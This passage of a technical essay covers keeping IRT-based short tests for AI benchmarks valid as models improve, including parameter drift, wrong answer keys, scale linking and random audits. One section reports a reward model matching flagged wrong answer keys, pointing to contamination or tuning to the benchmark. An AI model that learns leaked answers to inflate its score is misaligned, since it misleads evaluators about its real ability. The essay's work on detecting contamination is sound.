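The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that memory has a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Retained reasoning probably helps most on long games, where a model without it has to rediscover the rules, so it would change the games' relative difficulty as well as the average score.

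GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the provider adapter it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. A row of the response matrix therefore describes a model with a particular harness and effort setting. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepts general-purpose settings open to all users, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. That seems a fair rule for a leaderboard, but a calibration that mixes setups assumes that each item has the same difficulty and discrimination in all of them.

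When item difficulties change unevenly, the prediction errors show a pattern. Suppose a short test has 40 arithmetic items and 40 recall items that were equally hard for the source models, and a new model passes 32 arithmetic items and 19 recall items. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four items, so a gap of 13 is strong evidence that the two kinds are no longer equally hard. The model passes 64% of the short test, but if recall items make up 80% of the full benchmark, its full score would be only about 54%.

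### Three direct tests of changing difficulty

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, the study of a data-analysis agent at Meta. The study applied its fixed subset, spread over difficulty levels, and the underlying one-parameter model without recalibration to 299 runs of five other agent families with different frameworks, tools, harnesses and model configurations.

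With 200 questions, the subset's average error on later runs of the original agent was 1.40 percentage points, compared with 1.79 for random questions. On the other five families, the errors were 1.47 and 1.86. The subset therefore reduced error by nearly the same proportion in both cases, 22% and 21%. With the five families pooled, the subset combined with an IRT-based score estimator beat random questions at 11 of 12 test lengths, though not at every length within each family.

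Old data also seemed to add little. Calibrating on a single day's 14 runs gave an error of 1.41 points at 200 questions, compared with 1.40 for the full four weeks. The small difference probably reflects the method more than parameter invariance, because spreading questions over difficulty levels requires only a rough order of difficulty, which 14 runs can provide.

The test was also easy in some respects. The study covered 52 days, the agent was already mature, and 200 questions are 39% of the benchmark, so random sampling was accurate too. The transfer test didn't use estimated discriminations. An adaptive test that did use them had the lowest error on later runs of the original agent (1.03 points at 200 questions), but the study didn't try it on the other five families. The study recommends recalibrating after material changes to an agent's model, prompts or tools.

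Discrimination was much less stable when researchers changed the language of the items. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred models the same 250 school mathematics problems from Multilingual GSM (MGSM) in 11 languages, and the same 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. Because the same models answered in every language, any change in the item parameters had to come from the translation, the models' uneven command of the languages or estimation error.

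The study fitted a separate 2PL for each language and compared how the items ranked by difficulty and by discrimination. For difficulty, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 on MGSM and 0.47 on Global MMLU. For discrimination, it was about 0.10 on both. Kendall's W, the study's main measure, makes the agreement look better because even unrelated rankings give an average W of one divided by the number of languages. On Global MMLU, where chance would give 0.14, W ranged across subject areas from 0.13 to 0.32 for discrimination and from 0.42 to 0.64 for difficulty.

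Estimation error explains part of the low agreement on discrimination between languages, but probably not most of it. If the true discriminations had a standard deviation of 0.5 and didn't change between languages, two sets of estimates with 100 independent models would still correlate at about 0.70 for items of average difficulty and 0.53 for items two units harder. Dhar and colleagues also found that estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly within a language, though priors in the fit can inflate that agreement.

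Even difficulty changed considerably for many items. To compare scales, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the steadiest difficulty ranks as anchors. Of the remaining items, 48% on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. If none of the anchors shifted, the shares among all items are 36% and 24%. The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. On Global MMLU, Swahili had the most shifted items (69%). Science questions were generally more stable than others.

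Model rankings can stay accurate despite such shifts. Dhar and colleagues chose the more informative half of the items in one language and used it to rank held-out models in another. On MGSM, the correlation with the ranking on all items was 0.95 for items chosen with the 1PL and 0.96 with the 2PL. But half of a 250-item benchmark is still a long test, and random halves did about as well within a single language. On Global MMLU, where each subject area had only about 33 selected items, the correlation was 0.88 with the 1PL and 0.78 with the 2PL. Choosing items by pass rate alone did as well as the 1PL.

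Errors in difficulty have little effect on a ranking when all models take the same items, and shifts that are independent across items also partly cancel. With discrimination a = 1, independent shifts averaging 1.14 units in size would add an error of about 0.32 to a 20-item ability estimate, raising its standard error from 0.45 to 0.55.

The study tested only instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and it kept those models the same while translation changed the wording of the items. The results show that a and b can depend on features of the test that an evaluator might consider unimportant, but they don't measure how much a and b would change if stronger models took the same items.

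Human testing provides a longer record. Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, analyzed ten years of data from the College Board Physics Achievement Test. Some items became relatively easier and others relatively harder, depending on their content, reflecting changes in what American schools taught. Bock et al. found no evidence of drift in discrimination.

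This seems to conflict with the cross-lingual study, but discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, so drift in it could be easier to miss. Discrimination may also have been more stable for professional exam items given repeatedly in the same language than for translated, machine-scored benchmark questions. Both studies found that difficulty changes with content. For AI models, a new mix of training data is plausibly like a new curriculum, and training data can change much faster than a school system.

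### Items with wrong answer keys

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but they are still marked wrong on items with an incorrect answer key. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items have a wrong key and every model fails them. Wrong keys then account for 7% of failures for a model that passes 60% of the correctly keyed items, and 61% for a model that passes 98% of them.

In a short test, one item with a wrong answer key can limit the ability estimate. On 20 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model that misses only the faulty item gets a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.96, whether its true ability is 3 or 6. A model that also learned that item's wrong answer key from leaked data would get a perfect score and rank higher.

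Some of these errors are old. Land and Bikel describe a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, in which two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer is 240, but the answer key lists 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240. In another case, when a physics problem was converted to a ten-option question, 198.7 meters was marked correct instead of 209.1. The error carried over into a later benchmark for AI judges.

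Hofmann and colleagues suggest that discrimination can protect a test from mislabeled items by giving them less weight, and their MMLU results support this for models similar to the source models. The protection requires some source models strong enough to answer the mislabeled items correctly. Suppose an item's key is a common misconception. Weak models (ability −2) match the key 25% of the time by guessing, and average models (ability 0) match it 60% of the time because they make the same mistake. Calibrating on models in this range would give the item a positive discrimination of about 0.75 and predict a pass rate of 93% at ability 3. Models that strong would actually give the correct answer and almost always be marked wrong.

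A correct item can have the opposite pattern. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 items they fitted from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts had validated. Weaker models answered these six nearly at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. A 2PL would give such an item a low or negative discrimination, although the item might be very informative about a future model that is not misled by that option.

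To find wrong keys, Land and Bikel used the four-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here d is the highest pass rate an extremely able model would reach. The study estimated the abilities of 114 models, mainly from items on which stronger models did better. It then fitted each item with d = 1 and again with d = 0, and compared how well the two curves matched the models' answers. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key on that item.

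The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those in the fit. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding the unclear ones, 95% were mislabeled. Ranking items by low 2PL discrimination instead gave 72.5%. These figures rely largely on GPT-5.4's judgments of the answer keys, and those judgments are likely to agree with the answers of other strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias.

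The same analysis can reveal signs that a model was trained on the benchmark's answers. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the answer keys the method had flagged on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider contamination and excessive tuning to these benchmarks the plausible explanations, but the model's answers alone can't distinguish them.

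If strong models from different developers fail the same few items and give the same alternative answer on each, the answer keys for those items may be wrong. Someone still has to check each item, because a tempting wrong option produces the same pattern.

### Where old parameters are likely to hold

The table separates what researchers have measured from what seems likely for stronger AI models.

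| Change since calibration | Difficulty | Discrimination | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later runs of one agent | Order stable enough for a good subset | Useful in an adaptive test | Measured on one benchmark over 52 days |
| Other agents on the same benchmark | Order stable enough for a good subset | Not tested | Measured on five agent families |
| Translation | Partly stable | Mostly unstable | Measured on two benchmarks with small models |
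| Ten years of new students | Drifts with the curriculum | No drift found | Measured on one physics exam |
| Slightly stronger models in the same setup | Probably stable | Probably stable for items with many passes and failures | Inference |
| New tools, memory or long reasoning | Probably unstable | Probably unstable | Inference, with some support from ARC-AGI-3 |
| Models that pass items all source models failed | Unknown for those items | Unknown for those items | Follows from the likelihood |

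Item parameters estimated on past models are most likely to hold for a new model when its ability lies within the range of those models and it is tested in the same way. Even then, the order of item difficulty is more reliable than the discriminations, on which Fisher information depends most. Choosing items spread across difficulty levels requires only that order, which may be why a subset chosen this way worked on unfamiliar agents.

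Estimated scores are doubtful for models stronger than the best source model for at least two reasons. The chosen items become uninformative even if their parameters are right, and the parameters of harder items are uncertain or missing. The extrapolation experiments can't separate the two because they measured errors in estimated scores, not changes in a and b. A direct test would calibrate one benchmark separately on an older and a much stronger generation of models, using the same harness, and compare a and b for the items that both generations sometimes pass and sometimes fail. No such comparison seems to have been published for AI models.

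## How can a short test be kept valid as models improve?

A short test needs regular upkeep when the models it measures keep getting stronger. The work has a natural order:

1. Check that the new model's ability lies within the calibrated range.
2. Check that its answers fit the old item parameters.
3. Add harder items if the test has too few near the model's ability.
4. Link the scales, so that old and new parameters are comparable.
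5. Recalibrate once enough new models have taken the items.
6. Retire items that no longer separate models or that have leaked.

A random sample from the full benchmark then provides a check that doesn't depend on the item parameters.

### Is the new model within range?

A quick check is to count the items that the new model has a 20% to 80% chance of passing, according to the old parameters. If there are almost none, the results support a lower limit on the model's ability better than an estimate of it. For example, a model that passes all of 20 items with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0 probably has an ability of at least 1.2, since a weaker model would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

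The estimate should also lie below the abilities of several source models, because one or two strong models can't calibrate the hardest items. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used a reference panel of nine models to calibrate items in four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following constrained instructions and resisting sycophancy. They then tested five models from other families and compared each model's ability estimate from a short adaptive test with its estimate from all the calibrated items. For models within the panel's ability range, the two estimates differed by 0.13 to 0.24 on average, depending on the category. For models outside it, the average difference was 0.38 to 0.74 in three categories and 0.09 in the fourth, where the only model outside the range was close to its edge.

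### Do the answers fit the old parameters?

Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The most common one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

l = Σ [u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

Here u is again the scored answer (1 or 0), and P comes from the old parameters. Suppose a test has ten easy items with P = 0.9 and ten hard ones with P = 0.1, all with the same discrimination. A model that passes nine easy items and one hard one has an l_z of 0. Another that passes seven easy items and three hard ones has the same total and estimated ability, but its l_z is −3.0. Some items are probably easier or harder for this second model, relative to the rest, than the old parameters imply.

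A uniform shift leaves no such trace, because the ability estimate absorbs it and every P then matches the answers as well as before.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested both cases on 196 HarmBench items. They used system prompts to make models unusually cautious, either on every item or only on some, and set the alarm threshold so that 10% of unaltered models would trigger it. The statistic flagged 80% to 100% of the runs in which only some answers changed, but just 35% of those in which the instruction applied to every item. Comparing the model's ability with its earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. This check would be most useful for a newly released model, but such a model has no earlier estimate.

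Person-fit also works poorly on the items that Fisher information selects. When P is one half on every item, all answer patterns are equally likely, so none can look suspicious. A short test therefore needs a few items that are clearly too easy for the model and a few that are clearly too hard. The alarm threshold should be set using real models, as it was in this experiment, because l_z doesn't exactly follow a normal distribution when ability is estimated.

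### Adding harder items

The full benchmark may still have hard items that the short test left out, but the old calibration can't rank the ones that no source model solved. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an adaptive test quickly starts giving a stronger model these items, so they recommend updating the IRT model regularly.

Wang and colleagues generate new items instead. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, works as follows when a model falls outside the panel's range:

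1. Take a basic request and combine it with features that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection.
2. Run the new model on the result several times, and search for about 50 items that it passes roughly half the time.
3. Give those items to the nine panel models, with 40 attempts per model and item.
4. Estimate the new items' difficulties with the panel's abilities held fixed.
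5. Estimate the new model's ability again from the old and new items together.

The repeated attempts solve part of the calibration problem. In the harmful-request category, the best panel model has an ability of 1.05, so the one-parameter model gives it a 10% chance of passing an item of difficulty 3.3. It would usually fail a single attempt but pass about four of 40. Repeating attempts helps only if answers vary between them. If every panel model fails all 40, the item's difficulty is still unknown.

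Wang and colleagues report six cases in which they added items, five above the panel's range and one below it. The table shows three of the cases, where "short" means the adaptive test's items and "full" means all the old items.

| Model and category | Best panel model | Before: short / full | After: short / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 1.05 | 4.91 / 3.60 | 3.12 / 3.28 |
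| phi-4, harmful requests | 1.05 | 2.76 / 2.19 | 2.80 / 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | 2.18 | 1.78 / 3.13 | 2.35 / 2.96 |

Adding the new items reduced the average gap between the short and full estimates across all six from 0.68 to 0.31. The stated standard errors were then only 0.02 to 0.05, far too small to explain the remaining gap. Forty attempts at one item measure performance on that item precisely, but they don't make the item more representative of the ability being tested.

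Searching for items that one model finds difficult can also select items that exploit weaknesses peculiar to that model. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on the panel models, the estimated item difficulties implied that one model should pass 83% of its harmful-request items, although the search had aimed for half. Harder items should therefore come from several strong models, or from people who haven't seen any model's answers.

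### Putting new and old items on one scale

Newer models calibrated separately end up on a scale with its own zero and unit. If the IRT model holds for both the old and the new models, three linear formulas convert one scale to the other, as *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* sets out:

θ_old = Aθ_new + B

b_old = Ab_new + B

a_old = a_new / A

Rescaling multiplies θ and b by A and adds B to both. The shift B cancels in θ − b, which becomes A times as large. Since a is divided by A, a(θ − b) stays the same, and so does the chance of passing.

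Anchor items, which appear in both calibrations, determine A and B. The simplest method matches the mean and standard deviation of their difficulties:

| Anchor item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 1 |

A is the ratio of the old standard deviation to the new one, 1.5/1 = 1.5. B is the old mean minus A times the new mean, 0.5 − 1.5 × (−1) = 2. A model with ability 0.4 on the new scale therefore has ability 1.5 × 0.4 + 2 = 2.6 on the old scale. Without the link, it would look weaker than an old model with ability 1. Discrimination is divided by A, so an item with a discrimination of 1.8 on the new scale has 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 on the old one.

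### When an anchor has changed

The link assumes that the anchors haven't changed. Suppose the third one has leaked into training data, so its new difficulty is −0.5 instead of 0. The standard deviation of the new difficulties then falls to 0.76, A rises to 1.96 and B rises to 2.79. This one leaked item makes the same model appear to have an ability of 3.6 instead of 2.6.

Three anchors are too few to tell which one is bad, because any two of them fit a straight line perfectly. The ability estimate is 2.6 without the third anchor, 3.8 without the second and 4.7 without the first. With 30 anchors, a single bad one would stand out and would affect the estimate much less.

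The direction of the changes also matters. In a simulation from *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, 20% of the anchors drifted by 0.5, and the typical error in B rose by 18%, from 0.049 to 0.058, with almost no bias. Leaks are worse because they only make items easier. If a fifth of the anchors became 0.5 easier and A stayed at 1, a link based on mean difficulty would overstate every new model's ability by 0.1, however many anchors there were.

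Evaluators can screen the anchors before linking. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses Lord's χ² statistic, which compares the change in an item's parameters between two calibrations with the estimation error in both. Another method fits a provisional link, removes the anchors furthest from it and fits again. With few models, a changed item can easily pass the first test. If most anchors have shifted together, the second method removes the stable ones instead.

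Long-running human exams have the same problem. The international school study TIMSS treats its trend items as unchanged between rounds. In *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, Park, Lee and Xing (2016) examined 21 of these items from 1999, 2003 and 2007. They found evidence of two hidden subgroups of students, which contradicts the assumption that an item has the same parameters for everyone.

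### Links that rest on a few shared models

AI evaluators can give new items to old models, which exam boards can rarely do with past examinees. Models that have answered both the old and new items then link the two sets, in place of shared items. Li and colleagues used this method to join item sets they had calibrated separately, which was easy because every model had answered every item.

Public benchmark records usually have far fewer shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress up to August 2026. In one case, seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of the evaluator METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new version against the old was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). An eightfold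 rise on the old version would correspond to a twelvefold rise on the new one, with a range of 8.4-fold to 18-fold across the confidence interval.

The other link, from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, had six shared systems. Its slope was 0.98 after a logit transformation and 1.31 on the raw scores, so the choice of scale affected the conclusion. For either link, the slope had to differ from 1 by at least about 25% to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the same noise and spread of scores, detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 31 shared systems for the first link and 23 for the MMLU link. Costa recommends deliberately choosing shared systems from different model families and across the old range of scores.

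These were regressions between benchmark scores, but an error in A has the same effect in IRT. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, so the link is least accurate for the strongest models. In the three-anchor example, if A is 10% too high and the link still passes through the anchors' means, the model at 0.4 is off by 0.21 and a model at 3 is off by 0.6.

### Refit everything or keep the old parameters fixed?

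Concurrent calibration re-estimates all the items and models together each time new data arrive. It uses all the evidence, but old models' ability estimates change with every update. Fixed-parameter calibration holds the anchor items at their old values and estimates only the new items, so earlier results stay comparable. However, it also keeps earlier errors. If the first calibration overestimated an anchor's discrimination, the estimate stays too high until someone refits that item.

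When the anchor items' parameters are held fixed, the new models' ability distribution should not be fixed too. Suppose the new models have abilities around 2 on the old scale and pass 18% of items with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 3. Fixing their average ability at 0 would pull the difficulty estimates for those items toward 1. *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population?*, a study of depression questionnaires, follows the standard advice to fix the anchor items and estimate the new group's distribution freely.

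Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, compared the two approaches on AI benchmarks. They started with one dataset, added others one at a time in random order, and predicted each test model's accuracy on the dataset just added. They used two suites, the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks (395 models) and MMLU's 57 subjects (428 models). Their IRT model estimated several abilities, and they chose anchors by clustering. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and full rankings.

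| Suite | Anchors per dataset | Random items | Full refit | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU subjects | 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU subjects | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU subjects | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

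Fixing the parameters barely reduced accuracy. With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was 2 to 3 percentage points, and it stayed stable as the suite grew. Each update also took the same amount of work, while a full refit took more with every added dataset.

The advantage over random items is less clear. It disappeared on MMLU at 25 anchors. Using 100 anchors per subject takes about 40% of MMLU, including every question in the smallest subjects. The IRT estimates also used each model's answers to the anchors of earlier datasets, while the random baseline did not. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination gave much larger errors than choosing items by clustering. On the leaderboard suite, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100.

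The experiment added datasets, not stronger models, so it supports using fixed-parameter calibration to extend a benchmark suite but doesn't show that the old anchors hold for a new generation of models. Running both methods on the same data, as *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* did with questionnaires, is a precaution that takes little extra work. If the results disagree, that suggests a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the anchors still hold because both methods assume they haven't changed.

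### Linking one period at a time

A third approach calibrates the items separately for each period and then combines the results. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* for the Duolingo English Test, whose item bank is too large to refit easily at every update.

Each period's Bayesian calibration produces many draws, each a set of parameter values consistent with the data. For every draw, the method finds the linking constants A and B that best align the anchors' response curves with those of a reference period. The penalty for a large mismatch grows roughly in proportion to its size instead of its square, so a single changed anchor has less influence on A and B. The spread of A and B across draws shows how uncertain the link is, and that uncertainty carries over to every linked item.

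The method then combines the estimates from each period, giving more weight to the more precise ones and counting the prior only once. Suppose an item appears in four periods, each giving an estimate with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 2, of which 1 comes from the prior. Adding the four precisions gives 8, but this counts the prior four times. Counting it once gives 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, so the standard error is 0.45 rather than 0.35.

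On four quarters of data, the combined item locations correlated at 0.998 with those from refitting all the data at once, and the log discriminations at 0.991. The stated uncertainties were 2% to 9% too small on average. However, each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and the method assumes different test-takers in each period. AI evaluators often reuse the same models, so the method would count those models' answers twice. Its most useful feature for AI benchmarks is probably that it keeps the uncertainty of the link, since A and B may be estimated from very few models.

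### Retiring items

An item that every current model passes should leave the active test, but its parameters should be kept because the item may still be useful for testing weaker models and old results depend on it. Replacing all the anchor items at once would break the link between the old and new scales. Replacing them gradually avoids this, but errors accumulate with each link. If each link adds an independent error of 0.1 to B, nine links add about 0.3.

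Leaked items need to be dealt with quickly. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a maintenance plan for Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, of which 615 are public and 205 are private. The plan is to retire any public item that appears to have been memorized, recalibrate the rest and rescore the published models. Each release has a version tag so others can cite the exact item parameters they used.

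They also plan to review any model whose abilities on the public and private items differ by more than two standard errors. This threshold may be too strict, and might flag more than half of uncontaminated models. The stated confidence intervals imply a threshold of about 0.12, but the median difference was already 0.13 before the release, when no model could have seen any item. A threshold based on those pre-release differences would be better, and 95% of them were below about 0.45.

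### A random audit sample

All the checks so far depend on the selected items or their parameters. An audit sample does not, because it is drawn at random from the full benchmark, including items that the calibration dropped. The new model takes it alongside the short test. If the short test predicts a full score of 80% and the model passes 70% of a large audit sample, the prediction is too high, whatever the cause.

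To have an 80% chance of detecting an error of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs about

n = 7.85 × variance / δ²

items. With a plain average, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's true score. The evaluator can reduce it by averaging u − P over the audited items, where P is the chance of passing that the short test predicts for each item. This is the same idea as the AIPW correction, and items without parameters can simply get P = 0. The table uses the earlier example benchmark, with a = 1.5 and difficulties with a standard deviation of 2, and assumes that the predictions are roughly right about which items are hard.

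| Error to detect | Score 70%, plain average | Score 70%, using predictions | Score 90%, plain average | Score 90%, using predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 165 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 points | 660 | 315 | 285 | 160 |
| 3 points | 1,830 | 880 | 785 | 445 |
| 2 points | 4,120 | 1,980 | 1,765 | 1,000 |

These numbers are for a very large benchmark. If the benchmark has only 1,000 items, 660 falls to about 400.

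An audit of about 100 random items would therefore usually catch an error as large as 13 points, roughly the size of the error that ridge regression made on stronger models. Small errors take a larger audit to detect, but an evaluator who runs 660 random items already has a good estimate of the full score and hardly needs the short test. A large audit therefore makes sense only if many later runs will rely on the same short test.

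The audit can be split across several new models. Testing five models on about 130 audit items each can reveal a 5-point bias common to all of them, if the short test's own random error is small. Each model should get a different random sample, because otherwise one unusually easy sample would affect all five comparisons.

An audit can't detect contamination or wrong answer keys that affect the whole benchmark, since the full score contains the same error. Finding these problems requires private items and manual checks of the answer keys.

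### What a report on a short test should state

Costa lists what a forecast based on benchmarks should disclose, including the benchmark version, the linking function and the exact system tested. For a short test, the equivalent list would be:

- **Target:** whether the result estimates ability, the full-benchmark score or a ranking, and for which version of the benchmark.
- **Setup:** the model, its tools and harness, the reasoning budget, the number of attempts and the scoring method.
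- **Calibration:** the number of source models and families, their dates and range of abilities, the IRT model and any priors.
- **Items:** how many there are, how the evaluator chose them, and how many items the calibration dropped because every model passed or failed them.
- **Range:** the new model's estimated ability beside that of the best source model, and the number of items it had a realistic chance of failing.
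- **Link:** the number of anchor items or shared models, the values of A and B with their uncertainty, and the result without the most influential anchors.
- **Error:** the error on held-out model families, including stronger ones if possible, beside that of a random sample of equal length.
- **Audit:** the number of random items, the difference from the short test's prediction, and the smallest error the audit could reliably have detected.
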